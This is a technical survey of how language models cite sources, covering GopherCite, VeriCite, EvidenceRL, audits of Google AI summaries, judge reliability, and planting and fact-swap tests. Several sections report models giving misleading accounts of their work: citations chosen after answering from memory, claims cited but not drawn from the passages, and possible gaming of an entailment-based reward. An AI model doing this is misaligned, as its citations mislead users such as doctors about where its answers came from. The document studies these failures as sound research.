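Menick and colleagues also had GopherCite say "I don't know" when even its best answer had a reward score below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its short answers and more than 80% of its longer explanations were good. The reward score was a better guide to which questions to skip than the probability the model assigned to its answer.

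Declining questions also means losing some good answers. Out of 100 short questions, GopherCite would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it attempted them all. If it attempted only 70 and got 90% right, it would give 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, avoiding 13 bad answers but losing 17 good ones. That makes sense for the doctor with the Belderol question, who can look up the label, but less sense for someone who has no other source.

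The threshold can only filter out answers whose faults lower the reward score. If the reward model gives a false answer a high score because the quotation seems to fit, the system will show that answer.

### Supported answers that were false

GopherCite did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. Raters found only 22.4% truthful when they saw the same answers without the quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers. So at least 36.9% of the answers were supported but false, more than three-fifths of the supported ones.

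When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters had instructions not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false. Their comments suggest that they noticed the problem, but they accepted the answers anyway because the evidence matched the wording so well.

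Menick and colleagues trace part of the failure to the format, which requires the model to always answer and always quote a source. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the model has nothing to quote for the true answer, but it can easily find the slogan. This pushes it towards the false answer. Letting it answer from common knowledge, with those answers clearly marked as having no source, would reduce that pressure.

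The original Gopher, which gave no evidence, was truthful more often, at 31.0%. But it also avoided more questions, and an evasive reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The two models gave answers that were both truthful and informative at nearly the same rate, 21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite.

### Answer first or evidence first

GopherCite writes its answer before its quotation. Menick and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities:

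P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

In the last term, the answer is already fixed, and the model selects a quotation to match it. Suppose a model learned an old Belderol limit of 40 mg from its training data. Once it has written "40 mg", the quotation that fits best is whichever line mentions 40 mg, perhaps the limit for patients with healthy kidneys.

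An evidence-first design reverses the order:

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(evidence | question, documents) × P(answer | evidence, question, documents)

If the model has to copy "In moderate renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg daily" directly before it writes the dose, "40 mg" would be an obvious contradiction. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026) recommends putting evidence first in humanities research, so that the evidence constrains the explanation and researchers don't end up "hunting for decorative sources". *Attribute First, then Generate* describes a version for longer texts, in which the system selects passages from the sources, plans the sentences, and then writes each sentence from the passages assigned to it.

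Putting the quotation first doesn't prove that the model used it. The model can still choose a quotation that suits an answer it was already likely to give. Many current models also reason before they reply, and if the answer appears in that reasoning, the order of the quotation and the answer in the reply makes little difference.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Every Sentence*, went further and divided the work between two models in a system called ReClaim. One model reads all the documents and copies out a complete sentence, and a program ensures that the sentence exists. The other writes the next claim from the question and the sentences chosen so far. It doesn't see the documents, so it can't take a fact from an uncited passage, though it can still draw on its own training. ReClaim reached a citation accuracy of 90% in their tests. That score came from an entailment model,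 which checks whether one text follows from another, so it measures whether the claims fit the chosen sentences, not whether those sentences were the best available.

Direct comparisons of the two orders are hard to find. Yeginbergen and colleagues ran ReClaim alongside their own constrained method, which puts the claim first. With Qwen3-8B, ReClaim found the right evidence more often on all three question sets, scoring 44.0 against 17.4 on BioASQ. With Gemma-3-12B, it did better on ASQA but much worse on the other two. ReClaim also used specially trained models and the other method didn't, so these results don't isolate the effect of order.

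Having the model quote its evidence before it answers is still the better default when the answer should come from the documents. The drawbacks are small, and the interface can still show the answer above the quotation.

### VeriCite: checking before the final answer

A second pass can check whether the evidence supports the claims, as well as whether the quotations match. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) builds the check for support into the writing process. The system first drafts an answer from five retrieved passages, with a citation for each statement. An entailment model then checks each statement against the passages it cites, and the system deletes any statement that doesn't follow from them.

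The system then goes back through the passages one at a time. The language model decides whether each passage is useful and, if so, answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model checks these statements too, and a program attaches the passage number to each one that passes. Finally, the language model combines the remaining statements from both rounds into one answer and keeps their citations. This last step is mostly editing, since the model no longer has to match sources to claims.

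Qian and colleagues tested VeriCite with five open models on four sets of questions. VeriCite raised the average citation score by 5.9 to 12.1 points, depending on the model, compared with asking for citations in the prompt. The average correctness score changed by less than one point in either direction. On questions that needed explanations, correctness fell by 1.4 to 2.2 points with every model.

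They also removed the entailment checks. With Llama3-8B on ASQA, this lowered the citation score from 77.7 to 68.9 but left correctness at 41.6%. The checks improved the match between claims and sources without making the answers more accurate.

The citation score also depends on which model checks the statements. On 200 questions, it was 80.1 with the entailment model, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0 when Llama3-8B checked its own statements. A separate checker is therefore worth using, even if it is small.

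The citation score is based on an entailment model, which favours VeriCite because it filters its statements in the same way. VeriCite also doesn't check the final rewrite. It instructs the model to preserve the meaning of the verified statements, but the model could still merge "do not exceed 20 mg" and "in mild impairment" into a sentence about all patients. Running the entailment check again on the finished answer would catch some of these errors.

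### EvidenceRL: rewarding supported reasoning

Checks like VeriCite's run every time the model answers. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, put the entailment model into training instead. In their main experiment, a model reads the record of a heart patient, writes out its reasoning and lists five possible diagnoses. A program scores three things:

- Format is 1 if the output is valid JSON and 0 if it isn't.
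- Correctness is the share of the diagnoses that closely match the reference diagnoses.
- Grounding is the probability that a section of the record supports the reasoning, minus the probability that it contradicts it. It runs from −1 to 1.

Tamo and colleagues rescale grounding to run from 0 to 1 and give it double weight, so the total works out as:

reward = format + correctness + grounding + 1

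The model produces several answers for each patient, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

With Llama-3.2-3B, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Diagnoses that were wrong and contradicted by the record fell from 11.6% to 2.4%, and the accuracy score (F1) for the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. Other models gained less; with Gemma-3-12B, correct and supported diagnoses rose from 31.0% to 38.0%. On questions from the American bar exam, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were correct and supported rose from 18.8% to 41.0%, while its overall accuracy rose only 3.4 points, to 60.7%.

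Most of the gain in accuracy came from rewarding accuracy. When Tamo and colleagues left out the grounding reward, Llama-3.2-3B reached an even higher F1 score of 57.5. Adding that reward lowered F1 by three points but raised the model's average grounding score from 56.4 to 77.0. Training by imitation alone cut Gemma-3-27B's grounding score from 37.1 to 1.2, which suggests that the model had learned to copy the form of a cited diagnosis without learning to base one on the record.

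A model trained against one entailment model may learn to score well with it without supporting its answers any better. Tamo and colleagues therefore scored the answers again with a different entailment model. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported still rose for all five models they trained, but by 1.0 to 16.0 points, whereas the original scorer had shown a gain of almost 30 points for Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers attribute the difference to the second scorer's lack of medical training, though some of it could also come from the models adapting to the first scorer.

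The formula has some undesirable effects. It gives a set of entirely wrong diagnoses with fully supported reasoning the same reward as a set of entirely correct ones whose reasoning the record neither supports nor contradicts. The grounding score also uses only the section of the record with the strongest result in either direction. If the physical exam supports the reasoning at 0.9 and the imaging report contradicts it at −0.8, the score is 0.9, with no reduction for the contradiction.

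The reward also doesn't measure whether the retrieved documents are accurate or whether the model relied on them. Tamo and colleagues report a "faithfulness" score, which is the share of correct answers whose reasoning the evidence supports, but the model could still have chosen its answer first and justified it afterward. The program itself searches the record for the supporting section, so the model earns nothing for pointing to the right one. A developer who wants doctors to check the diagnoses would have to add a reward for pointing to that section.

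## Checking that a quotation exists and supports the claim

A program may confirm that a quotation is genuine, but the quotation may still not support everything the model wrote. Suppose a model tells the doctor: "Patients with moderate kidney disease should take no more than 20 mg of Belderol a day, because higher doses cause dizziness." It quotes the label: "In moderate renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg daily." The quotation supports the limit but doesn't mention dizziness. A busy reader who sees "20 mg" in both places may not notice that the reason is unsupported.

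### The check in four steps

A verifier can catch this kind of gap by working through the answer in order:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. See whether each claim has a citation.
3. Match each quotation to the source by program.
4. Judge whether the quotations alone establish the whole claim.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this sequence to test how well models back up medical answers. The choices made at each step affect the final score.

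The first choice is how small to make the claims. Zhang and colleagues used whole sentences and had a model discard those with nothing to check, such as transitions. The Belderol sentence would be one claim under this method, but two if the verifier separated the limit from the reason. Smaller claims show exactly where the problem is, but splitting can lose facts. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, had a model break up the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. People who checked 100 of the summaries found that the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six, and no later step would have checked those facts.

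The verifier also needs a rule for which claims a citation covers. Zhang and colleagues credited each citation only to the nearest claim before it. GPT-4.1-mini often put all its citations at the end of an answer, so only 49.6% of its claims counted as cited. When a citation could cover the previous five claims, 86.3% counted. The narrow rule is better for readers, who need to know which quotation belongs to which sentence.

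For the third step, the program accepted small differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. It also accepted an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appeared in the source in the right order. As with GopherCite, the omitted words may include an important condition, so it would be safer to reject ellipses and let the model give two separate quotations. This change would affect at most 7.3% of any model's quotations.

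In the last step, a judge model received the question, the claim and its quotations. Like GopherCite's reward model, it didn't see the rest of the source. The judge could use the question for context, such as the patient's age, but not as evidence. It rated each claim as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. If the quotations contradicted any point in a claim, the whole claim counted as contradicted. The judge was told to choose the harsher verdict when it couldn't decide.

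### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues used four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A model wrote 222 questions from them, such as how to classify a 62-year-old man's blood pressure of 145/90. Another model selected the relevant sections in advance, so all 14 tested models read the same text. The researchers asked the models to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to each claim.

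The percentages below are shares of all the claims each model made. The last column adds the claims for which a later search found better quotations.

| Model | Claims | Cited | With a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
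| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost identical results except when the judge required a quotation to fully support its claim. A developer who checked only that the quotations were genuine would have rated the two models equally. The gap persisted in two repeats of the test, in which Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% for full support, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%.

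GPT-4.1-mini had problems at a much earlier stage. Half of its claims had no citation, and only 66.2% of the quotations it gave matched the guideline. Constrained decoding or automatic repair could help with its copying errors, but neither would help Opus 5, whose quotations were all genuine.

The evidence missing from Opus 5's quotations was usually in the sections it had read. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the guideline sections and each of the 345 claims that had partial support but included a detail the quotation didn't mention. The model found supporting text for 316 of these claims, which raised the share of claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. A developer could run the same search before showing an answer to the user.

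The 85.1% may be somewhat too high. A program confirmed that the new quotations were in the guidelines, but no separate judge confirmed that they supported the claims. The search also can't show that Opus 5 used this text.

### Why partial support is so common

In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The guideline passage it quoted gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. The starting week might come from elsewhere in the guideline or from the model's memory, and a doctor reading the quotation can't tell which.

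About 87% of Opus 5's shortfalls were extra details like this. Most of the others were overstatements, such as turning a treatment that doctors "may consider" into one they "should" give, or applying advice for people with diabetes to everyone. A better quotation often won't fix an overstatement. If the guideline only says "may consider", the model has to change its claim.

Longer claims contain more details to support, which explains some of the gap between the models. Just over half of Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But even among claims with fewer than 25 words, the quotations fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4, its score on quoted claims would have risen only from 37.8% to about 45%.

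The prompt also contributed by asking for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for one that supported every point in the claim, Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 75.6% to 88.2%. Quotations became 27% longer on average across all the models. That adds little reading, so the longer instruction is the better default.

### Strict and lenient standards

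By a lenient standard, a claim passes if its quotation supports at least one of its points. By a strict standard, the quotation must support them all. Suppose a claim contains four details, and the quotation has an 80% chance of covering each one, independently of the others. The chances of passing are:

Lenient: 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%

Strict: 0.8⁴ = 41.0%

Opus 5 had a similar pattern, scoring 97.7% on the lenient standard and 37.1% on the strict one. The lenient score mainly shows that its quotations were on the right topic. It doesn't separate claims with one small gap from claims whose most important detail has no evidence.

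Only the strict standard matches the definition of support, but it doesn't distinguish a missing starting week from an irrelevant quotation. A useful checker should therefore also identify the unsupported detail, so that the model can find evidence for it or delete it.

Strict scores depend more on the judge. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and tested it against two of the paper's authors, who labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 91.4% and 88.6% of the claims, and with each other on 91.4%. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had rated fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated partially supported, one annotator thought four deserved full support and the other thought five did. If the judge underrated the same share of Opus 5's partially supported claims, the model's true score would be around 46%. The sample is too small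 to rely on that figure, but the judge seems more likely to be too strict than too lenient.

Two other judges also scored GPT-5.4 far above Opus 5, but their scores differed. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, Grok 4.3 found full support for 29.6% of Opus 5's and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's, while DeepSeek had found it for 37.8% and 76.9%. A comparison between models is therefore fair only if the same judge scores both.

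### When the model cites from memory

In the clinical study, a program could search for each quotation in a known document. If a model cites sources from memory, the verifier first has to find out whether each source exists.

In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), Mobini, Algaba and Ginis gave GPT-5.5 the details of 1,000 scientific papers and asked it for 20 relevant references for each, without search tools. The model did the task once with low reasoning effort and once with high effort, which lets it reason for longer before answering. A program searched for every reference in four bibliographic databases. It counted a reference as verified if the title and authors were similar enough to those in a database entry and the first author's surname matched exactly.

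The program verified 78.3% of the references written with low effort and 84.8% of those written with high effort. The rate rose in every research field compared, by 1.8 to 12.0 percentage points. A list of 20 references written with high effort still contained about three that the program couldn't verify.

Mobini and colleagues called references with no good match in the databases "unresolved" rather than fabricated, because some may be real works that were cited with badly wrong details or that the databases don't include. The share of unresolved references fell from 12.4% to 6.8% with high effort, while the remaining references were possible matches. A verifier can use the same categories to decide which references a person should look up.

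A verified reference can also have wrong details. The program ignored the year when it matched references, so a real paper with the wrong date could pass. In a separate comparison, the details were correct in 61.5% of references with low effort and 71.7% with high effort. The study didn't test whether the works were relevant or supported any particular claim.

OpenAI's summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning mentioned checking authors and titles more often at high effort. But at the same effort level, the papers whose summaries mentioned more checking didn't have consistently better references. Harder papers might have led to both more caution and more errors, which could hide a benefit of checking. A model without search tools can only check its references against its own memory, so the references still need to be looked up even if the model reports having checked them.

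### Medical answers with web sources

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced a checking system called SourceCheckup in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They asked seven models 800 common medical questions and used SourceCheckup to assess 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

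These percentages are easy to misread because they count whole responses, and a single unsupported statement makes a response fail. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. Patients can use the rate for responses to judge how likely an answer is to contain an unsupported statement, while the rate for statements lets developers measure how common the problem is.

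Wu and colleagues report that doctors' independent assessments supported their findings. But the models they tested are now old, so the figures are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current systems.

### One in nine claims in Google's summaries

*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, November 2026) reports that one in nine claims lacked support from the cited sources. The figure comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April. Google returned an AI summary for 7,583 of them. The researchers had Grok 4.1 Fast split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages its summary cited.

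| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Sources disagreed with each other | 1.4% |
| A source contradicted the claim | 2.7% |
| No source mentioned the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% that lacked support. In one case, a summary said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but a cited page said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

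Some of the apparent failures came from the audit itself. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which made up 14.2% of the citations. If those sites supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers saved the page. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category appeared to have support, compared with 94.8% in health. For the claims they checked, the 11.0% figure is therefore more likely too high than too low.

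Unsupported claims were also concentrated in certain summaries. Of all summaries, 41.9% had none, while 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims. If unsupported claims had been spread at random, only about a quarter of summaries with the median of 12 claims would have had none.

### A much lower score on health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a far less favourable result. In September 2026, the researchers put 3,611 health questions to Google and collected the AI summaries. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the checkable statements. That figure excludes factual claims with no citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements.

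This is hard to reconcile with the 94.8% that Xu and colleagues found for health. Their figure came from only 74 summaries, and the searches were mostly short. Agnoli and colleagues used longer questions written to test medical chatbots. But the difficulty of the questions can't explain most of the gap, because even on their simplest questions the rate was only 52.2% before they corrected for the judge's errors.

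The audits also used different standards. Xu and colleagues checked single facts and accepted support from any page the summary cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked longer statements against only the pages attached to each one. Suppose a Google summary correctly gives the Belderol dose but attaches the supporting link to the next sentence. The claim would pass the first audit but count as uncited in the second. The second approach is more realistic for a reader following the links.

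Oumi, the company that made the judge used by Agnoli and colleagues, had also found weak support for Google's AI summaries when it tested 4,326 searches with short factual questions. According to Search Engine Land, their accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But The Decoder reported that the share of correct answers not fully supported by the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. Oumi counted whole answers, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 11.0% either.

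### How far to trust an automated judge

The judge in the health audit was HallOumi, a small model trained to check text against documents. Agnoli and colleagues compared it with human coders on 100 statements. The coders accepted 67 of them. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67, or 76.1%, and 3 of the other 33, or 9.1%. If *T* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should therefore report:

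reported share = 0.761 × *T* + 0.091 × (1 − *T*)

HallOumi's reported share in the full audit was 47.1%, so *T* is (0.471 − 0.091)/(0.761 − 0.091), or 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction is based on only 100 statements. Anyone using an automated judge can make the same correction, but it adjusts only the overall rate and doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

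A verifier who will read only the claims that a checking tool flags needs to know how often the tool passes bad ones. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool for checking legal answers and compares its verdicts with those of two people with legal training. The tool flagged 87.5% of the claims that these annotators questioned, but three quarters of the sample were claims it had already flagged. The published figures imply that the annotators questioned 11 of the 35 claims it had passed. In ordinary use, where a tool might pass most claims, it would probably miss a much larger share of the problems.

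The table compares how often people agreed with the judges in four studies. A pass means the judge found the claim supported, and a failure means it found a problem.

| Judge | Passes that people agreed with | Failures that people agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in Zhang and colleagues | 30 of 30 | 34 or 36 of 40, depending on the annotator |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, in Xu and colleagues | at least 38 of 40 | 60 of 60 |
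| HallOumi, in Agnoli and colleagues | 51 of 54 | 30 of 46 |
| The legal tool in *GANDR* | 24 of 35 | 77 of 96 |

These results show that a judge can be reliable on one kind of verdict and poor on the other. HallOumi's passes were usually right, but a developer who deleted everything it failed would have removed 16 supported statements out of 46. The results can't be used to rank the judges, because the material and the rules were different.

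People also disagree about borderline claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three model judges with two annotators. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with the other on 80.4% to 90.2%. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement.

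A majority vote among several judge models doesn't settle where the line between pass and fail should be. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a vote averages the judges' different thresholds, and that only cases labelled by people provide a fixed reference. People should therefore label a sample of both passes and failures from the system's own documents, using a written rule for partial support, and repeat this whenever the judge model or its prompt changes.

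## Testing whether the model relied on the passage it cites

A cited passage can exist and support the claim even if the citation is post-rationalized, meaning that the model answered from memory and then picked a passage that agreed. If a system searches for sources only after the model has answered, its citations can't show what the model used. A model that reads documents and writes its own citations may have used the passages it cites, but the finished text doesn't show whether it did. Researchers test this by changing the documents, asking the same question again, and looking at what else changes.

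Wallat and colleagues describe two things that should happen if a citation is faithful. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited passage, the model should change its answer or turn to other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant text to a different passage, the citation should not change.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction in three steps:

1. They gave a model a question and five passages, and got an answer with citations.
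2. They copied a few words of a cited statement into another passage.
3. They asked again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that statement.

The copied text was usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". A model that has cited an article about emperor penguins for the bird's size should not switch to an unrelated article that happens to end with those two words.

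The model was Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and was built to answer from retrieved documents. The researchers ran a compressed version on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. When they planted the words in a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. It did so in 55% of cases when the answer already cited the document for something else, and in 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it.

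The 57% therefore comes from one model and the placement that attracted the most citations. It measures how often the bait worked, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized.

### Heath Ledger and the cartoon

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although it still had the article about Ledger.

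They always planted the four consecutive words with the most letters. On Natural Questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%).

Several differences could explain why this is so far below 57%, including the model, the choice of words and the method of counting. Wallat and colleagues appear to have counted only the 63% to 70% of answers that repeated the original statement. Their 57% would be roughly 36% to 40% of all attempts. Khan and Bhuyan counted every attempt, because the model repeated the chosen words in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything.

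### The control without planting

A model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a control in which the planted words were missing:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

The control rate is zero by design for a passage the model had seen but not cited. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model then repeats its original answer because the researchers had set it to always choose its most probable next token. Planting therefore accounts for all of the 14.0%.

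They also swapped in a passage from a different question. This changes more than four words, so they had to run a control without the planted words. In that control, the models cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 1 for the Belderol dose and passage 2 for a side effect. A researcher plants words about the dose in passage 2 and counts whether the new answer cites passage 2 anywhere. It probably will, because passage 2 still supports the sentence about the side effect. Counted this way, the base model cited the altered passage less often than in the control, in 79% to 90% of cases compared with 100%. The control rate was 100% because the researchers had chosen only passages that the answer already cited. Without the control, the 79% to 90% would have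 looked like evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim whose words they had planted, the effect was 10.6% to 19.7%. Only the 10.6% figure came from enough questions to be reliable. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, but they say they looked for citations attached to the planted statement, which would keep the worst of this error out of their 55% figure.

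### Training for correct answers doesn't fix citations

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which are models trained to run their own searches before answering. Other teams had built all three from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers for matching a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan compared each agent with its base model, so differences in size or original training data can't explain the results.

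The researchers used about 500 questions from each of four collections. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages. All the models received the same five passages and the same instructions. The table gives the percentage of claims whose citation moved to a previously uncited passage.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
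| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents clearly improved on the base model. R-Search was worse on all four collections, although only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. This lack of improvement is to be expected, because the rewards don't depend on whether a citation points to the passage the agent relied on for its answer.

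The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more in either direction. On Natural Questions, a seven-point drop would halve the rate. The results therefore make a large improvement unlikely but do not rule out a modest one. Khan and Bhuyan also stopped the agents from searching, so that every model would have the same evidence. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own documents.

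The rates varied much more between collections than between models, so a developer who wants to know how a system behaves on drug labels should run the test on drug labels.

### What does a moved citation show?

Khan and Bhuyan take the Heath Ledger case as an example of a model citing a source it did not use. The model certainly didn't get the answer from the cartoon summary the first time, but the test doesn't show where it did get it. The citation would change whether the model remembered who played the Joker or read the article about Ledger both times and attached the wrong number the second time.

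A citation can also stay the same when the model didn't rely on it. Suppose a model gives the Belderol dose from memory and then carefully chooses the passage that best supports it. A few stray words elsewhere won't change that choice, so the model will pass the planting test.

Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection themselves. They had told the model to answer using only the passages, and the altered passage did contain words from the claim, so the model may have cited it because it was following that instruction. This doesn't explain the cartoon citation well, because "Heath Ledger plays the" names neither the role nor the film. It is a better explanation when the four planted words contain the whole fact, but the researchers didn't check by hand how often that happened. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, where they may attract more attention.

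When a citation moves, the safest reading is that the model chooses its source partly by surface wording. That is a good reason not to treat its citations as a record of how it reached an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

### Inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, to learn how it chooses citations. They asked it each question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They told it to cite the document only if it was relevant.

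The researchers then used activation patching. They copied some of the numbers the network computed in one run into the same place in the other, and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of opening a citation bracket rather than ending the sentence. If copying numbers from the run with the relevant document makes the model more likely to cite, that part of the network contributes to citing.

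Citing depended on many attention heads, which move information between words, and on many of the layers that process each word. No single component controlled it. Disrupting one particular head removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

In an important early step, the network detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and carried this signal forward to the point that determined whether the model would cite. The question was identical in both runs, yet copying the numbers at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. Matching names in this way could help explain the cartoon citation. The plot summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker, both named in the question, and the planted words added the name in the answer. But van Dort and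 Heuss studied a different model and didn't run the planting test, so the link is a guess.

They could also change the citations without changing the answers much. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with little effect on whether its answers were correct. Weakening some of these components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

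Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering instead of following from it. The experiments fit that idea but don't establish it, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, and the two processes could share components. The detailed analysis also used single documents with one simple fact each, a much simpler task than answering a doctor's question about several labels and guidelines.

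### Changing the fact itself

A more direct test of reliance is to change the fact in the passage and see which version the model gives. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this mostly with dates. They found a date that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false date, it had followed the passages. If it repeated the original date, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

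In one case, the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone, and the model wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. This shows that the model took the year from the passages. In another case, the altered passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, but the model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the passages for it.

The table shows how often six small and medium-sized open models repeated the original value, and how many of those answers carried a citation.

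| Model | Claims from memory (%) | Of these, cited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 66 of 70 |

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. A citation therefore did not indicate whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

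The edits have to be thorough. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage edited to say that an Olympics took place in 2029 could still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that read the year from the title appeared to have used its memory. After they corrected this mistake, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B appeared to use its memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

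The edits also have to be believable. When the researchers moved dates by 120 to 200 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 16.3% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years. A model shows good judgement if it rejects an implausible claim, such as a nineteenth-century Olympics broadcast, so the smaller edits give a fairer estimate of how often it ignores its sources. In about a quarter of all its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date but warned that the source looked wrong, which is more useful.

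This test shows whether a model would follow a source that has changed, but it can't fully settle whether the model used the passages for its original answer, when they agreed with its memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any documents for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. It may have been using the passages all along, or only once they disagreed with its memory.

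### Shortcuts that don't work

Rerunning every question with altered documents takes a lot of compute, so a developer might hope to spot unfaithful citations with less. Abbas and colleagues first tried entailment models, which were no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

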